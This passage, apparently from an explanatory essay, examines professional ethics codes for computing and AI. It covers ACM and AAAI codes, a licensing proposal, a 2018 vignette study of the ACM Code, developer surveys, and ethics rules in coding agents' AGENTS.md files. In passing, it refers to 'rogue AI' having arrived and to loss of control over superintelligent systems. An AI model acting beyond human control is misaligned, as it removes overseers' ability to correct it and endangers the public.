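Section 3 of the Code is a better basis for a duty on ACM than the word "collectively" in principle 1.1. "Collectively" describes computing professionals acting together, which they could do through a union or another society. Section 3 applies to leaders "whether in the workplace or in a volunteer professional capacity", which includes ACM's president and Council members, so they should encourage the profession to meet its social responsibilities. Principle 3.7 also creates a duty to ensure that missing standards of care are developed, which hardly any individual could do alone. These principles don't specify what ACM should do about AI, but doing nothing would be difficult to reconcile with them.

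In October 2022, ACM's policy office published nine principles for algorithmic systems. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (lead authors Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) describes them as consistent with the Code. It says that developers should assess a system's impact before deploying it, and that systems with a critical impact on life should have independent verification. When an organization finds a problem, it should document how it will fix it and under what circumstances it would suspend or terminate the system. The statement also concedes that market forces are unlikely to make companies weigh risks to society properly, so public policy has to make them do so. Vardi made a similar argument in 2019.

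The statement mainly covers automated decisions in areas such as jobs, credit and criminal justice. It does not mention loss of control or extinction, partly because it came out six weeks before ChatGPT. ACM's U.S. Technology Policy Committee issued several further recommendations in 2025, as AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) notes, but ACM does not appear to have taken a position on either danger. A 2026 column from the newsletter of ACM's AI group, posted on AIhub, comes closer, though it is its author's opinion and not ACM policy. It argues that ethics frameworks designed for single models cannot govern the emergent behavior of connected agents, and that practitioners must act in anticipation.

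ACM may also be the wrong body to lead. Vardi's 2024 column described an AI community split among several societies and a general sense that ACM "lost" the field many years ago. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that ACM is "embedded with these companies", which makes responsibility hard to discuss. Jim Larus, the magazine's editor-in-chief, wrote in July 2026 that ACM had shifted from a professional society to a publisher. Computational Complexity's *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026) quotes that editorial alongside one by Vardi, who was asking ACM to lead a conversation about the future of computing, much as he had for over three years.

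The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main society for AI researchers, adopted its own code on 28 January 2019, seven months after ACM. It took nearly all of the text from ACM's code, mostly changing "computing professional" to "AI professional". AAAI can suspend or expel members who violate the code. It kept ACM's call for extraordinary care with machine learning systems. AI professionals mostly build such systems, so this higher standard applies to most of their work. AAAI added nothing about catastrophic risk.

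### A binding oath

In 2018, ACM's president wrote in Scientific American that nobody knew whether the new Code would last as long as the Hippocratic oath. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants AI engineers to have something closer to that oath. In *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, Gosier (2026) interviewed her about a 2025 law review article's proposal to make AI engineering a licensed profession, like medicine or law, with a code of ethics that puts safety above profits. An association of engineers would set the standards, investigate violations, and discipline and protect its members.

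The most valuable part may be the protection for engineers, who Sharma argues could then refuse an order as contrary to professional standards without having to resign. ACM's president quoted a young programmer who was pleased to have the 2018 Code to show a boss who made an improper request, but that boss can still hire somebody else. If every qualified replacement were bound by the same rules and could lose a licence for breaking them, the boss would find it much harder to hire someone willing to comply.

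Sharma admits this is "not a quick fix". Professions develop when people doing the work can meet, share information and build common knowledge, and she would start by helping them do that rather than with a licensing law. That could take decades, and she did not expect rogue AI to arrive as soon as it did.

Foreign competition is another difficulty. Sharma doubts that the United States will slow down unless its rivals agree to, because comparably powerful models are coming out of China. Licensing has the same problem, since an American association could not discipline engineers in Beijing. Companies might also move their riskiest work to places that don't require a licence.

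A licensing board would also need to know what competent practice is. A medical board can judge a surgeon's conduct against what other surgeons do and extensive evidence about which operations work. No comparable standard exists for controlling a superintelligent system, and according to Hubinger, Anthropic does not yet have a plan for it. A board could still enforce narrower rules, such as requiring engineers to report dangerous test results and not mislead the public about them. The Code already contains both duties, so the licence would mainly add a penalty that an employer could not ignore.

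## Do codes of ethics change what developers do?

A licensing system could take decades to build, so it matters whether a code does any good without one. In the main experiment on this question, showing developers the ACM Code did not significantly change what they said they would do. But the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, and research on business codes suggests a code works better when somebody enforces it.

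### The 2018 experiment

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) describe a vignette study, in which participants read short invented situations and said what they would do. The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who got extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years of experience. The researchers recruited the professionals through a paid survey company.

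The researchers wanted dilemmas that developers actually face. In trial interviews, people had trouble recalling ethical decisions at work or seemed reluctant to discuss them, so the researchers collected posts tagged "ethics" from a question-and-answer site for software engineers. They sorted 82 of the posts into six topics, such as code quality, the collection of user data and the responsibility to report a problem. They wrote vignettes from these posts and added some from an older study of business students. After a trial with nine graduate students, they kept 11 vignettes, favoring those that had divided opinion.

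Two of the 11 scenarios resembled recent scandals. In one, an engineer took self-driving car code home from Waymo and joined a competitor. In the other, Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and kept pollution within legal limits only during those tests.

Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the backbone was the ACM Code, and saw a brief version with a link to the full text. Students in this group saw Draft 2, because the final version did not exist yet, and professionals saw the 2018 Code. Everyone then answered the vignettes in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

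For each vignette, the researchers compared the two groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher than the other's. Eleven tests at the usual 5% threshold would have roughly a 43% chance of at least one false positive if the Code had no effect, so the researchers used a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. They found no significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. Excluding two students who seemed not to have read the material did not change this result.

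The correction probably changed the result for one vignette, which was about intellectual property. Among professionals, 35 of the 49 who saw the Code (71%) chose option A, against 28 of 56 controls (50%). A Kruskal-Wallis test on those counts alone gives a p-value of about .02, which would normally be significant, but with the correction the smallest of 11 p-values generally has to be below about .005. The gap may well be due to chance, because the percentages for the two groups of students were almost the same on this vignette (45% and 47%).

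### What the experiment could have missed

The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), overstates the result. In the release, Murphy-Hill says more carefully that the team was "unable to find any effect". Later work has also relied on the result, including *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which cites it alongside other studies for the idea that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions.

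The result for the vignette on user data is too imprecise to show whether the Code had an effect. Of the professionals who saw the Code, 15 of 49 chose option A (31%), compared with 22 of 56 controls (39%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 27 percentage points lower to 10 points higher, so the experiment could not distinguish a two-thirds cut in that choice from an increase of a quarter. Reliably detecting a gap between 31% and 39% would have required about 470 people in each group.

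The students leaned the same way on this vignette, with 28% of those who saw the Code choosing A against 44% of controls. A few of 11 vignettes will show a lean in one direction by chance, so this isn't evidence that the Code worked. It is also unclear which answer would count as a success, because the paper's results don't show whether option A meant collecting more data or less. The paper prints the answer options only for the Waymo vignette and leaves the others to its supplementary materials.

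The control group also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compares the Code with a general appeal to ethics, and a bigger sample would not change that. If both made people more careful, the results would look the same as if neither did. A third group that heard nothing about ethics would have separated these possibilities. The comparison is still useful to a manager considering the Code, because most companies already claim to have high standards and the manager would want to know what the Code adds to that claim.

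The answers were also only stated intentions. A developer who refuses to do something in a questionnaire doesn't have to face an angry manager. The questionnaire forced a choice between two actions, but real developers can also ask a colleague, propose a safer design or report the problem to someone senior. Much of the Code's guidance is about such steps, so the forced choice gave it little chance to help.

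In some vignettes, the Code could have improved few answers because most participants chose the more ethical option without it. In the Waymo vignette, 147 of the 168 participants said they would stay late at work rather than take the data home, and the proportions were nearly the same with and without the Code.

The experiment is decent evidence that showing developers the Code once does not greatly change their decisions. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of studying the Code for a term, or of working for years at a company that takes it seriously. Only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students knew beforehand that ACM had a code. The researchers tracked whether students opened the page with the full text, but for privacy reasons did not track the professionals, who may never have looked at it.

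Nobody appears to have published a replication since 2018. A larger replication with vignettes about AI would be especially useful, because none of the six topics from the question-and-answer site was AI.

### The students who remembered Volkswagen

After the vignettes, participants could mention any news stories they had recognized. Nineteen students named the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to build test-cheating software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing to build the software (p = .013).

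The paper reports that 47 students chose option B on this vignette and 12 chose option A. Only 44 students had not mentioned the scandal, so B cannot have been the cheating option. Therefore, 12 of those 44 students, or 27%, said they would build the software.

McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they saw how their choices resemble famous scandals. This is plausible, but the finding doesn't show that remembering the Volkswagen scandal caused anyone to refuse. The researchers did not randomly choose which students knew about it, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Students also mentioned the scandal after they had answered, and someone who had just agreed to cheat might prefer not to bring it up. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it despite years of headlines, so mentioning it is a poor measure of knowing about it.

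Anandayuvaraj (2022), in a review also titled *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, notes that the sample behind this finding was very small. A proper test would show the news story to a random half of the participants before they answer.

The professionals' answers to the same vignette are more worrying. Assuming that option A was the same for them, 21 of the 49 who saw the Code (43%) said they would build the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 controls (38%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but both figures are remarkably high for people who had just read that ethics was the backbone of their company. At Volkswagen, according to McNamara and colleagues, engineers raised objections with management but did not go to the authorities.

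### Earlier research on codes

The 2018 experiment followed the design of one in *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (1998). In that study, Cleek and Leonard gave 150 business students a questionnaire with seven ethical scenarios and concluded that corporate codes did not influence their decisions. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and only two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect.

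One reason for the mixed results may be that codes affect only some people. Harrington (1996), in *The effect of codes of ethics and personal denial of responsibility*, asked information systems employees about computer abuse, such as writing viruses and sabotaging a competitor's security. Company codes had no effect on the employees as a whole but did affect those who tended to deny responsibility for their actions. Codes written specifically for information systems staff had a direct effect on attitudes to sabotage. Overall, codes mattered much less than a person's tendency to deny responsibility.

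Peterson (2002), in *Computer ethics*, similarly found that clear guidelines on using an organization's computers improved the ethical intentions of business professionals who believed weakly in universal moral rules. Those who believed strongly in such rules had highly ethical intentions whether or not their organization had clear guidelines.

If codes mainly help people who would otherwise make excuses, the average effect across all developers will look small even when the code is useful. McNamara and colleagues report no measure of either trait, and their groups were too small to split much further. But the ACM Code may not work like Peterson's guidelines, because a rule about the use of company computers can be much more specific than the Code's principles.

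Surveys of employees look more favorable to codes. *Codes of Ethics as Signals for Ethical Behavior* (Adams, Tashchian and Shore, 2001) compared 465 people at companies with codes and 301 at companies without. Those at companies with codes rated their managers, peers and themselves as more ethical, and felt more support for behaving ethically. *The effects of ethical codes on ethical perceptions of actions toward stakeholders* reports that professionals at firms with codes were less accepting of questionable behavior toward most stakeholders. *The Influence of Collegiate and Corporate Codes of Conduct on Ethics-Related Behavior* (McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield, 1996), one of the six positive studies, surveyed alumni about unethical behavior at work.

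Unlike the vignette studies, these surveys cover real workplaces but lack random assignment of codes. Companies with conscientious managers are probably more likely to write a code, and their staff would behave better even without one. The 2001 survey also measured what employees thought of their colleagues, and those who knew their company had a code may have assumed that everyone followed it.

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is the most useful summary. This meta-analysis statistically combines earlier studies of how unethical decisions at work relate to the people making them, the moral issues they face, and their organizations. Merely having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices, but enforcing one was associated with fewer of them.

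This fits the 2018 experiment fairly well, since McNamara and colleagues mention no penalty for breaking the Code at their fictional company. In practice, ACM investigates so few complaints that a developer at a large company has little reason to expect any consequences for breaking the Code. An employer could enforce it more easily, because it can discipline its own staff.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the meta-analysis. First, *Good apples in good barrels* notes that the finding on enforcement comes from a limited number of studies and that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, so enforcement may have the least effect on the people who most need it. Second, several factors in the meta-analysis predicted actual unethical behavior better than they predicted intentions. If the same is true of codes, vignette studies underestimate their effect.

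### What happens when developers raise concerns

A code can also fail because its reader lacks the power to act on it. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through an online recruitment service. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Eight respondents described companies that encouraged teams to collect more user data than they disclosed.

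The survey asked follow-up questions of the 123 people who saw ethical issues in their employer's software:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did they feel that their opinions on ethical issues were valued? | 75 of 123 (61%) did |
| Could they intervene when they noticed an issue? | 30 of 121 (25%) rarely or never could |
| Did they tell higher-level colleagues what they thought? | 23 of 122 (19%) rarely or never did |
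| Did telling them influence the final product? | 31 of 116 (27%) said rarely or never |

Most respondents who saw a problem spoke up, and most of those who did thought it made a difference at least some of the time. Respondents who spoke up more often also reported more influence, with a correlation of 0.585. This could mean that persistence works, but people may speak up more at companies that listen.

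Employers' priorities seemed to matter. Of the 22 respondents whose employers put release deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 whose employers put investors first. These groups are small, and the sample was unusual, with white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South each making up more than a quarter of it. The women were more likely than the men to feel that their opinions were valued, but the sample makes it hard to separate the effect of gender from that of race or country. The survey did not ask about professional codes, so it cannot show whether having one helps a developer win an argument.

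People who build AI seem to be held back less by ignorance of ethics than by difficulty applying it. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pant and colleagues surveyed 100 AI practitioners and found that most were familiar with AI ethics but had difficulty applying its principles. Rereading the Code would do little to remove the barriers, which included different interpretations of the principles and limited knowledge of AI.

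### Team discussions and rules for coding agents

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, propose that developers deliberate about ethics as part of their work instead of relying on codes. A team that discusses its own product can settle what a broad principle means in its case, which addresses the trouble Pant's practitioners had. They support the proposal with argument rather than experiment. Its scope is also narrower than the Code's, because they leave the question of whether to develop a tool at all to business ethics, outside the development team, whereas the Code lets professionals refuse such work on their own judgment.

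A newer approach is to write the rules for the AI instead of the developer. Coding agents read instructions from files in a project, often one called AGENTS.md. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, inspected 25 projects and picked out six examples of ethical instructions. One tells the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", which gives it little guidance. Another lists names, such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel, and tells the agent to check whether software treats equally qualified people differently. The second instruction is much better because anyone can check whether the agent has followed it.

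Gao and colleagues then searched for such instructions on a much larger scale, in 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 open-source projects. They used two language models to classify the text and checked samples by hand. Ethics-related statements appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Rules about accountability mostly required a human to approve what the agent does, and rules about transparency required the agent to explain its work and report it honestly.

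These figures probably overstate how much developers think about ethics. The researchers counted any instruction that matched one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and they acknowledge that some may just be good engineering practice. For example, a developer might require approval for changes only because the agent keeps breaking things. The instructions also mostly concern the developers and maintainers who work with the agent. They mention users of the finished software less often, and society and the environment rarely, which is nearly the opposite of the Code's emphasis.

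Gao and colleagues say that no one has tested whether agents obey such instructions. Treude and colleagues call for experiments that compare agents with and without them, but nobody seems to have published one that uses the ACM Code. This would be far easier than the 2018 experiment. Researchers could run the same agent on the same task thousands of times, with and without the Code in its instructions, and observe its behavior directly rather than ask about hypothetical choices.

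Even if agents behaved well, the people who use them might become less careful. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a research agenda on the ethics of coding agents, asks whether developers who rely on agents for a long time become less able or less willing to recognize ethical issues. It also proposes a vignette experiment on whether phrases such as "the agent decided" shift perceived responsibility away from the companies that sell and deploy agents. Harrington's results suggest this could matter a great deal, because denial of responsibility influenced computer abuse more than any code of ethics did, and an agent gives developers something else to blame.
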